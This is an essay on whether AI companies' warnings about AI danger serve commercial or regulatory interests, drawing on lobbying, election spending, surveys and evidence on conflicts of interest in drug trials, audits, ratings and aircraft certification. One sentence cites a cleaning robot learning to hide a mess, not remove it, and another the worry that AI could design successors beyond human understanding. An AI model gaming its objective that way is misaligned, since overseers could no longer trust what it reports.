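Huang has the same suspicion about the laboratories. It made no sense to him that the people building AI were also warning about the end of the world, so he told CBS that they had to have "ulterior reasons," though he added that he didn't know what those were (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*).

Elsewhere, he and others have argued more specifically that a warning advertises the product, creates demand for security software, or helps a laboratory win rules that burden its rivals. A company could be guilty of only one of these, so each charge needs its own evidence.

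### Warnings that advertise the product

A company that says its model could bring down a power grid is also saying that the model is very good at hacking. Journalists repeat the claim for free, and it may well reach potential customers, such as banks, that ignore software advertisements.

Anthropic (2026) made a statement of this kind in July, when it announced a political donation. It wrote that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. It had therefore offered the model only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing, so they could repair the flaws before attackers found them. Governments could read this as a warning, and companies with software to protect could read it as a reason to become customers. But the makers of the software can check whether the flaws are real, whatever Anthropic's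 motive.

Some of the industry's supporters make the opposite complaint. The investor Gavin Baker said in August that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI and making business harder (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’*). Amodei replied that the public's hostility came mainly from a lack of trust, which the industry could not fix with "a glitzy marketing campaign." He thought the industry would have to deliver the benefits it had promised, such as curing cancer, and admitted it hadn't yet.

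Baker's complaint and the advertising charge could both be right, because Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, and the people who make those businesses' purchases are mostly not the people who protest against data centers.

### Warnings that create demand for security

At a Goldman Sachs conference on September 10, Huang said everyone was talking about cybersecurity because companies had new products on the way. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* quotes him asking what better way there was to "create demand than to create a problem." Axios took him to mean the cybersecurity sector, but the charge is more serious if it includes AI developers, because a laboratory can train a model to hack, frighten companies with it, and then sell them a model that finds their weaknesses.

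A sales motive explains some of the warnings about hacking, but it does not easily explain what happened in July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI had said anything, and OpenAI gained no obvious benefit from its admission. The Federal Trade Commission has since demanded information about safety incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic. A seller of security software would also be expected to emphasize dangers that the software can reduce, but a bank cannot buy a product that fixes Amodei's central worry, that AI will design its own successors faster than people can understand them.

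### Warnings that win helpful rules

In July, Huang told Mike Allen of Axios that some companies hoped for "regulations to their advantage," as Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* reports. He named nobody. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had named Anthropic on October 14, 2025, when he accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He also blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting startups, according to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. In August 2026, Sacks added that a federal AI agency would be a "DMV for AI," with models waiting in long queues for approval. (Sacks has an interest too. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* notes that he made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies.)

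This charge can be true even if nobody is lying, because obeying a rule often costs a large company about as much as a small one. If a law required $10 million a year of testing and paperwork, that would be 2% of the revenue of a developer that takes in $500 million, and about 0.03% of what Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026.

The charge is even stronger for *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the trained model so that anyone can run a copy. Suppose a rule required every developer to monitor how people use its model and to be able to withdraw it. Anthropic could do both because its customers reach the model through computers it controls, but a developer that has published its model could do neither. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to letting the makers of patented drugs write the approval rules for generics, and counts restrictions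 on open models as the first pillar of Amodei's safety proposals.

Anthropic answered Sacks within a week. Its co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing," according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, pointed to SB 53, the California law on frontier AI, which exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He also wrote that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic customers, so the company would gain nothing by harming them.

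Dario Amodei's reply is less complete on open models. He wrote in July 2026 that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good," according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). But whoever defines "dangerous" decides which open models are allowed. In a post that the newsletter The Code reproduces, he supported government testing of open models once they come close to the frontier. Anthropic also did not sign an open letter against restricting open models, which Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI signed.

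Huang's account of the laboratories' motive has changed. In July he thought they wanted favorable regulation. By September he said they wanted relief from existing laws and weren't asking for more. Amodei is asking for new laws and for a narrow antitrust waiver, so each account is partly right.

### Butter, margarine and bootleggers

The economist George Stigler gave the charge of regulatory capture its standard form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule that raises prices can bring a few companies a large gain each while costing each of millions of customers very little. The companies therefore organize to get the rule, and the customers lose too little to organize against it.

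Stigler expected companies to seek the state's help in keeping out new competitors, suppressing substitutes for their products, and encouraging products that people buy along with theirs. Butter makers, for example, would like to suppress margarine and encourage bread. He tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and where railroads carried freight over long distances and so faced little competition from trucks.

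An open model that anyone can run competes with the models a laboratory charges for, whereas models of every kind increase demand for Nvidia's chips.

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by another economist, Bruce Yandle, describes how moral conviction and profit can lead different groups to support the same rule. Some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking on a Sunday was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because it closed the legal shops for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the rule, and the bootleggers had money to give them. Evidence that the Baptists were sincere therefore doesn't rule out that the bootleggers profited, or vice versa.

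The bootleggers can also affect how legislators write a rule. *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), by Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler, describes how environmentalists and producers of high-sulfur coal supported the same changes to American air pollution law in 1977. As a result, new power plants had to install scrubbers, which remove sulfur from the smoke, even if they burned low-sulfur coal from the West. Switching to the cleaner coal would often have been cheaper, but requiring scrubbers protected the sales of the Eastern mines that produced high-sulfur coal.

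A rule can also be good even if it enriches a company. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, endorsed international limits on them. It stood to profit from selling the replacements. The ozone layer is slowly recovering.

Yandle's account fits both sides of the AI dispute. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that 235 companies, including Nvidia and the Linux Foundation, signed the letter defending open models. The Linux Foundation has promoted open software for decades, and Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models.

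### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Advertising | Warnings grow with the products, and fade if they start to cost sales |
| Demand for security | Warnings concentrate on dangers that a product for sale can reduce |
| Regulatory capture | The laboratory prefers rules that cost its rivals more than itself |
| Sincere belief | Warnings began before there was anything to sell, the laboratory accepts rules that bind it, and people with nothing to gain agree |

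Several of these can be true of the same company or person, so evidence that Amodei means what he says doesn't rule out that Anthropic is seeking an advantage.

The warnings are older than the revenue. In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) while he worked at Google, five years before he co-founded Anthropic and seven before Anthropic first earned $41 million in a year. That paper is much milder than his recent essays. Its main example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase or learn to hide a mess instead of removing it.

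This makes it hard to believe that either man invented the danger to sell a chatbot. But even if both were sincere early on, investors may have favored founders with their beliefs. If many people start companies with different beliefs, and investors prefer founders who describe AI as world-changing, the founders whose companies survive will believe in enormous risks and also profit from talking about them.

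Altman's policy proposals have changed more than his stated fears. Reason, a libertarian magazine, cites his 2023 call for international oversight as a reason to distrust incumbents who ask for regulation. Hong notes that Altman later argued that regulation would hinder AI companies, and now echoes Amodei. Circumstances may have changed his mind each time, but someone who heard only his proposals would think the danger had gone away and then come back.

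### Whom the rules would bind

The capture charge makes the most checkable prediction, because Anthropic has published what it wants.

| Rule that Anthropic supports | Effect on Anthropic | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans for developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Must comply | Large rivals must comply, startups are exempt |
| Government power to slow or block dangerous models | Could lose a release | Other frontier developers face the same risk |
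| Testing of open models near the frontier | Little, since it sells access to its models | Falls on developers that publish their models |
| Curbs on *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers | Protects its models from copying | Falls on imitators, chiefly Chinese ones |
| Tighter controls on chip exports | Little direct cost | Falls on Chinese developers and Nvidia |

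The top two rows are difficult for Sacks to explain. Anthropic was far above the revenue threshold when it supported SB 53, and a government that can block dangerous models would probably look first at the most capable ones, which include Anthropic's. A purely selfish Anthropic would also have asked for the bottom three. That doesn't prove bad faith, and the case for export controls doesn't depend on who profits from them. But lawmakers have good reason to examine the details of those three more skeptically, particularly the definition of a dangerous open model.

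Sacks's worry about startups is also weaker at the frontier than elsewhere. Anthropic's computing contracts run to hundreds of billions of dollars. A newcomer would have to raise that much to reach the frontier, and $10 million of paperwork wouldn't stop a company that could. Kahn similarly points out that San Francisco has food safety rules and still has more than 3,000 restaurants. That comparison makes regulation look somewhat better than it should, because a city with 3,000 restaurants can lose a few, while there are only a handful of frontier developers. A long approval queue could also preserve the leader's advantage, even if every company waits the same number of months.

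### What the warnings have cost

Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic was the only frontier company refusing to sell to firms under Chinese control, and that it gave up significant revenue by doing so, but he published no figure. Anthropic's revenue has grown so fast since then that the loss can't have been crippling. That growth is also weak evidence that the company's warnings are sales talk, because customers may be buying the models because they like them.

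The political harm is easier to see. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) points out that a company out of favor with the Trump administration risks losing government contracts and a say in policy. Anthropic already had a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon that it could lose. Semafor's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship repair tour in DC* reports that the administration saw the company as hindering the effort to stay ahead of China, and that Amodei was trying to mend relations. He has since fought with both the Pentagon and the White House over how the government should use AI, as well as over his warnings. In June 2026, the administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

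If the warnings were only a way to increase sales, Anthropic would have had good reason to soften them at that point, but it spent more money promoting them. Someone determined to believe in regulatory capture could reply that a company accepts losses under one administration to get rules from the next, and nothing in the record rules that out.

### Lobbying by both sides

Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each spent more on federal lobbying between July and September 2026 than in any earlier quarter. Their filings show $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The watchdog group POGO put the combined total at $7.5 million, well above the $5.79 million those figures add up to. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, because Nvidia uses a definition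 in the tax code and the other two use the one in the lobbying law. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

Nvidia's lobbying spending has grown fastest of the three, from $640,000 in 2024 to about $6 million in 2025. It spent about that much again in the first nine months of 2026. These sums are tiny for such companies. Nvidia earns its quarterly lobbying budget in about two and a half minutes, and Anthropic earns its own in about 16 minutes.

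Nvidia and Anthropic both lobbied on export controls, which Anthropic wants to tighten. OpenAI lobbied on safety oversight and on antitrust protection for companies that share information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*. Brendan Steinhauser, who campaigns for stricter rules, was wrong when he told Infobae that all the money was on the side of no regulation, as Anthropic's filing alone shows.

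### The midterm elections

Much larger sums went into the November elections, mostly through *super PACs*, committees that may raise and spend unlimited money on campaigns as long as they don't give it to the candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with money from Greg Brockman of OpenAI and from OpenAI's investors, and supports light federal regulation. Public First followed some months later and supports stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million of his own money.

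| Donor or group | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | more than $63 million | Electing supporters of stricter regulation |
| Leading the Future | at least $54 million | Electing supporters of lighter regulation |
| Anthropic | $40 million | Public education and policy work, with elections excluded |
| Meta | $40 million, after refunds | Super PACs for candidates friendly to AI |

The top two figures come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, and Public First supplied its own figure. Anthropic gave its money in two equal gifts to Public First Action, a nonprofit in the same network. Anthropic's condition is real, but a group that can pay for its educational work from one gift can spend more of its other donations on elections. Meta originally put up $65 million and got $25 million back in the summer,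 according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*. Meta called the refunds "adjustments."

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Public First backed Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, with $15 million, while Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Bores lost, but the attack on him angered OpenAI's employees, and Brockman withdrew a further $25 million he had planned to give.

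After that, both networks mostly avoided close races. In the end, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided at the time of the count, and 10 of Public First's 17. These success rates say little about influence, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats. When it took a risk in South Carolina, supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham, she lost. (Bloomberg puts its spending there above $4.1 million. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, report $4.8 million, which includes a closely linked committee.)

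Stigler's theory predicts that an organized industry prevails over an inattentive public, but in 2026 the industry was divided and the public was paying attention. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Byron Donalds, the new governor-elect of Florida, supported state AI rules even after Leading the Future spent over $2 million on his behalf. Still, blocking a federal law is much easier than passing one, and a group that wants fewer laws can succeed without winning any of the high-profile races.

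The totals also depend on which donors are counted as AI donors. The technology investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, both mainly to Republicans. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million. He has endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, but little of that money had much to do with it.

### Witnesses with less to gain

Hinton left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, gives similar warnings, and neither man needs to sell a model. The third winner, Yann LeCun, who worked for Meta for many years and now has his own company, considers such fears badly overblown. Three people are too few to show that commercial interests explain the disagreement. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also have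 no AI laboratory to promote, yet they argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread slowly enough for society to adapt.

Jacob Coxon is a more unusual witness because he gave up money to speak. He had worked for three years on the first stage of model training, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He resigned on September 8, after four months at Anthropic and two months before his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. The account of his shares is his own. Mills also reports that he kept equity in OpenAI, so he still profits a little from his warnings if frightening statements raise the value of AI companies.

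Coxon's most useful claim is that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible phrases for the press, while he has heard "the same people express fear privately," as quoted in Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. If the warnings were marketing, they should be louder in public than in private. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan. This would be a strange reply from an employee trying to help sell shares a few weeks later.

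Coxon's evidence has limits. He is good evidence that people at the laboratories believe their warnings, and much weaker evidence that the warnings are correct. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals, while his thread accused both of his employers of acting irresponsibly. (He was worried mostly about what competition would do to them later, so the two statements don't quite contradict each other.)

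### Surveys of experts

Comparing risk estimates by employer would test the charge better than any single resignation, but the best-known surveys weren't designed for this. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate was a 5% chance that AI leads to human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. So the worry is not confined to a few companies seeking investment. But the figure combines academics with company employees, and only about 15% of those invited took part.

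In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament that asked AI specialists and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records at predicting world events, for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among the specialists and 0.38% among the superforecasters, who mostly don't earn their living from AI. We would expect this eightfold gap if working on AI inflates people's fears, but also if the specialists know something the superforecasters don't, or if people who already fear AI choose to become specialists.

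Comparing survey answers by employer would have the same problem. If Anthropic's staff gave higher estimates of the risk than Google's, working at Anthropic might have made them worry, or the company might have hired people who were already worried. Asking the same researchers before and after they change jobs would better separate these explanations. It's also unclear whether being paid by an AI company should raise or lower someone's estimate. An employee with shares may want AI to seem powerful, but probably doesn't want to believe that their work endangers everyone.

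### Donors to the safety movement

Many organizations that warn about AI depend on donations, and critics say this gives them an interest too. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Politico reported in 2023 that the organization's money paid for AI policy fellows in congressional offices. Another large donor is Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype. Both he and Coefficient Giving have supported Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero.

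A group that exists to prevent a catastrophe would lose its income if everyone stopped expecting one. That gives it a financial reason to raise false alarms, so its warnings deserve skepticism for the same reason Nvidia's reassurances do. Such groups have far less money at stake than Nvidia, but their incentive isn't necessarily weaker. An organization that gets its $5 million budget from one foundation may be more anxious to please its donor than Nvidia is to please any single customer.

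Most of the donors have no business that depends on AI being dangerous, but some own part of a laboratory. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested in the company. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister. These ties don't show that anybody distorted a conclusion, but Anthropic's critics have a point when they object to counting the company and the groups its investors fund as independent witnesses.

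The overlap will probably grow. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which has had a market price since November. If much of that money goes to AI safety, as seems likely given what they care about, the budgets of the organizations best placed to criticize Anthropic will rise and fall with its share price.

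## What other industries show about payment and safety judgements

Outsiders cannot tell whether a charity whose budget rises and falls with Anthropic's share price will judge Anthropic fairly. Other industries have had this problem for much longer, and researchers have sometimes been able to compare paid judgements in those industries with unpaid ones, or with the truth.

### Drug trials

Drug companies pay for most trials of their products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, pooled 75 papers on whether this funding affects results. It was published by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research. The papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to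 find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. So if half of the independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

In Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), the review's senior author, Lisa Bero, called this "definitive evidence" of bias. But the review itself grades its evidence as only moderate on results and low on conclusions. It also has little evidence on side effects, where findings are the closest thing in medicine to an AI safety claim. Only four papers covered them, and sponsored studies could have been anywhere from a third less likely to almost three times as likely to report favorable findings.

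The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and better on *blinding* (keeping people from knowing who gets which drug). A reviewer relying on those checks would have passed them. But bias can enter before a trial starts, when somebody decides what to test. Lundh told ScienceNordic that companies may compare a new drug with an outdated one, or with a low dose of a rival drug. Bias can also enter when researchers write their conclusions, which matched the results less often in the sponsored studies.

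*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials that tested the same antidepressants and antipsychotics against the same rivals but had different funders, so companies choosing better drugs to fund can't explain the differences it found. For example, Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials funded by Effexor's manufacturer, Wyeth, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug looked 49% more effective when its own manufacturer sponsored the trial, and its chance of being the best drug in the trial rose from 39% to 67%.

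Most of this gap came from selective publication. Suppose two drugs are equally good, and each wins 10 of 20 trials by luck. If the maker of one drug publishes all 10 wins but only 4 of the losses, readers see it win 10 trials out of 14, although nobody has falsified anything. Something like this happened with antidepressants. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) compared journal articles with the files of the FDA, which receives trial results whether or not a journal prints them. The FDA considered 38 of 74 trials positive. Of the other 36, 22 never appeared in a journal and 11 appeared in a form that made them look successful. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials were positive.

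Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish a trial unless the researchers registered it before they began, which makes it harder to hide a bad result. Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect was smaller after the rule was introduced, and smaller among registered trials than unregistered ones. Other things changed in those years too, so the rule may not be the only cause. Sponsors still usually get favorable results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of trials funded only by industry favored the sponsor's product, against 80% of those with mixed funding. This comparison doesn't control for which drugs were tested, so better drugs could explain part of the difference.

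### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best experiment on paid auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator for two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The law required certain factories to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent the results to the regulator. The rules already had safeguards that reformers often recommend. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor caught cheating could lose its license.

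These safeguards had not worked. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees to carry out, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could no longer shop for a lenient one.
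- They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the colleges' readings earned more.

Toward the end, the colleges also took measurements at some plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect them. The readings for particles in boiler smoke show what had been going on. An unusually large share of the auditors' figures fell just below the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it:

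| | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Colleges' readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors found 7% of plants over the particle limit, while the colleges found 59%. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely passed about 29% of readings under the old system and about 5% under the new one.

Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly in wastewater. Capping the highest 1% of readings nearly halves this figure, because a few extremely dirty plants affect it a lot. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the study, it had used those penalties on about one plant in ten, cutting off their water or power.

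Because every plant in the new system got the whole package, we can't tell from the experiment how much each part contributed, but some results are suggestive. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation just when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus had an effect, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed then could explain the rise. Auditors who had recently had a reading rechecked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, presumably because they expected more checks.

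Duflo and colleagues argue that central payment, random assignment, rechecks and an adequate fixed fee depend on one another. If a central fund pays but the plant still chooses its auditor, auditors can still win work by being lenient. If auditors are randomly assigned but nobody rechecks their work, they can still take bribes, and if a fixed fee doesn't cover the cost of the work, they have a reason to skip it.

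### When the borrower pays for the rating

Credit rating agencies have the same arrangement as the $480 factory audit. They grade how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually chooses and pays the agency.

In the early 1970s, Moody's charged bond issuers for ratings, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* Moody's ratings were higher on average until 1974, when Standard & Poor's began charging issuers as well. Standard & Poor's ratings then rose to the level of Moody's, but only for bonds that promised higher fees or had weaker credit. This is unusually good evidence for a study without random assignment, because both agencies rated the same bonds and only one changed its source of income.

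Later work agrees with it. Among the studies that Duflo and colleagues cite, Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found a larger gap in their ratings where the first agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) looked inside a single agency. Its surveillance team, which had no business to win, judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that rated them for clients, and the difference predicted later downgrades. (Investors aren't neutral either. A fund that owns a bond doesn't want to see it downgraded.)

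The pressure seems to grow when there are few clients. Thousands of companies issue ordinary bonds, but a small number of banks packaged most of the mortgage securities of the 2000s. Jie He, Jun Qian and Philip Strahan (2012) found that securities from large issuers lost more of their value than similarly rated ones from small issuers. The difference was mainly among securities sold at the height of the boom. The official inquiry into the financial crisis reported that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top grade in 2006.

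The economist Linda DeAngelo explained in 1981 why an auditor with more clients has less reason to lie. Suppose an auditor has *n* clients who pay equal fees. An honest bad report loses the client with probability *h*, and a false good report, if discovered, loses all the clients. If the chance of discovery is *c*, the auditor can expect to lose less money by lying when *cn* is less than *h*. With *h* at 50%, a chance of discovery above 0.25% is enough to keep an auditor with 200 clients honest, while an auditor with 4 clients stays honest only if the chance is above 12.5%.

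A large audit firm can be open to pressure even from a client that provides little of its revenue, because that client may matter a great deal to the partner who signs the report. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000. That was well under 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, but Enron was a major account for the Houston office and for the partners who ran it.

### People who believe their own biased judgements

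Psychologists doubt that most auditors know the truth and decide whether to tell it, as the arithmetic assumes. Soon after Andersen collapsed, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave accounting problems that the rules did not clearly settle to 139 auditors who had just moved from Andersen to another large firm. Some read that the company whose accounts they were judging had hired them, and others that an investor had. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time and the second group 21%, even though the clients were imaginary and nobody stood to lose any business.

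In a second experiment, groups of four people negotiated the sale of an invented company. Each group had a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each, and all four received the same information. Afterward the advisers privately told the experimenters what they thought the company was worth. They earned extra money if their estimate was close to that of a panel of professors, which was $14 million. The sellers' advisers said $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The advisers knew that their roles had influenced them, but the bias they admitted to explained only about $1 million of the gap. In a third experiment, 57% of the advisers bet that their private estimates were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% of the estimates were.

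How the advisers were paid made no significant difference to their private estimates. Those on a fixed fee leaned toward their own side about as much as those on commission did. This suggests that working for one side is enough to distort a judgement, which is awkward for reformers. But each pay scheme had only about nine advisers on each side, with a few dollars at stake, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of money.

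In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them, a process they call *moral seduction*. If that is right, harsher punishment for fraud won't help much, because people who think they are being fair don't expect the punishment to apply to them.

In Gujarat, the same audit firms became more honest as soon as their incentives changed. This is compatible with the earlier finding because the tasks differed. An auditor who writes down a pollution reading without measuring it knows that it is false, while the value of an invented company is a matter of opinion, as is an accounting question that the rules leave open. Payment incentives and rechecks can stop people from lying about a reading, but they probably do less when there is no reading to recheck.

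### Why declaring an interest may not help

The easiest remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this by asking people to estimate the value of coins in a jar. The estimators saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, and received advice from someone who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimator guessed too high. These advisers suggested about $20 on average when their incentive was kept secret, and about $24 when it was disclosed. Estimators discounted the advice more after disclosure, but not by enough to offset the increase, so their estimates were less accurate than when the incentive was secret.

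*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) gives two reasons for the higher advice. Some advisers exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say. Others feel that a warning frees them from their duty to be fair. Listeners did better when they saw the biased advice next to unbiased advice, which gave them some idea of how much to discount.

Other experiments have found that disclosure helps, especially when advisers get feedback or can lose their reputation. But Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in laboratories where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. In medicine and many other fields, the adviser is usually sincere, so the listener has no obvious lie to correct for.

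Competition between advisers may be a better protection. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, by Deck and Tracy, concludes from another coin-jar experiment that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But it matters a lot who those clients are. In that experiment, the people who chose the adviser also relied on the advice, so they had good reason to reward accuracy. In Gujarat, the factories chose the auditors but the regulator relied on their reports, and competition drove the price below the cost of an honest audit.

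### The Boeing 737 MAX

In aviation, manufacturers' employees do some of the regulator's work. The FAA has delegated parts of certification to private individuals for decades because it could never employ enough specialists to check every component. Since 2009 it has let Boeing appoint engineers who remain on Boeing's payroll but act for the FAA when they approve a design.

Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Several official bodies then examined how the aircraft had been certified.

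The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA initially delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016. Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system. It later raised the maximum distance the software could move the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but did not send the FAA any certification documents that detailed the change. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers said they did not.

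An international panel of aviation authorities reported in 2019 that the FAA's staff did not know enough about MCAS to assess it independently. The office that supervised Boeing's program had about 45 people to oversee roughly 1,500. The panel also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on some engineers who acted for the FAA.

The House Transportation Committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had needed more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, a delay he considered catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four of the Boeing engineers who represented the FAA knew of the test result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had passed it on. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of such engineers said they had experienced undue pressure. Boeing also had a lot of money at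 stake, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

Delegation does not always fail. American airlines flew for years with hardly any passenger deaths while manufacturers' employees approved many of the parts. But crashes are public and independent investigators publish their causes, so a false judgement about an airliner has a fair chance of being discovered. The false judgement at Boeing came out after the second crash. Congress responded in December 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve Boeing's representatives individually and by making it illegal to interfere with their work. It kept delegation because the FAA still lacked the staff to do without it.

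### Nuclear plants and chemical plants

Companies sometimes police one another well. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American electric utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps its reports confidential, but it has read out the grades at a meeting of the industry's chief executives, and those with the lowest-graded plants disliked hearing their results in front of their peers.

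Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) studies the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The title refers to nuclear utilities' belief that another serious accident anywhere would turn the public against all of them. That gave each utility a reason to care how the others ran their plants. Because they sold electricity in separate territories, they lost no customers by sharing what they had learned. The insurer most of them used took INPO's grades into account.

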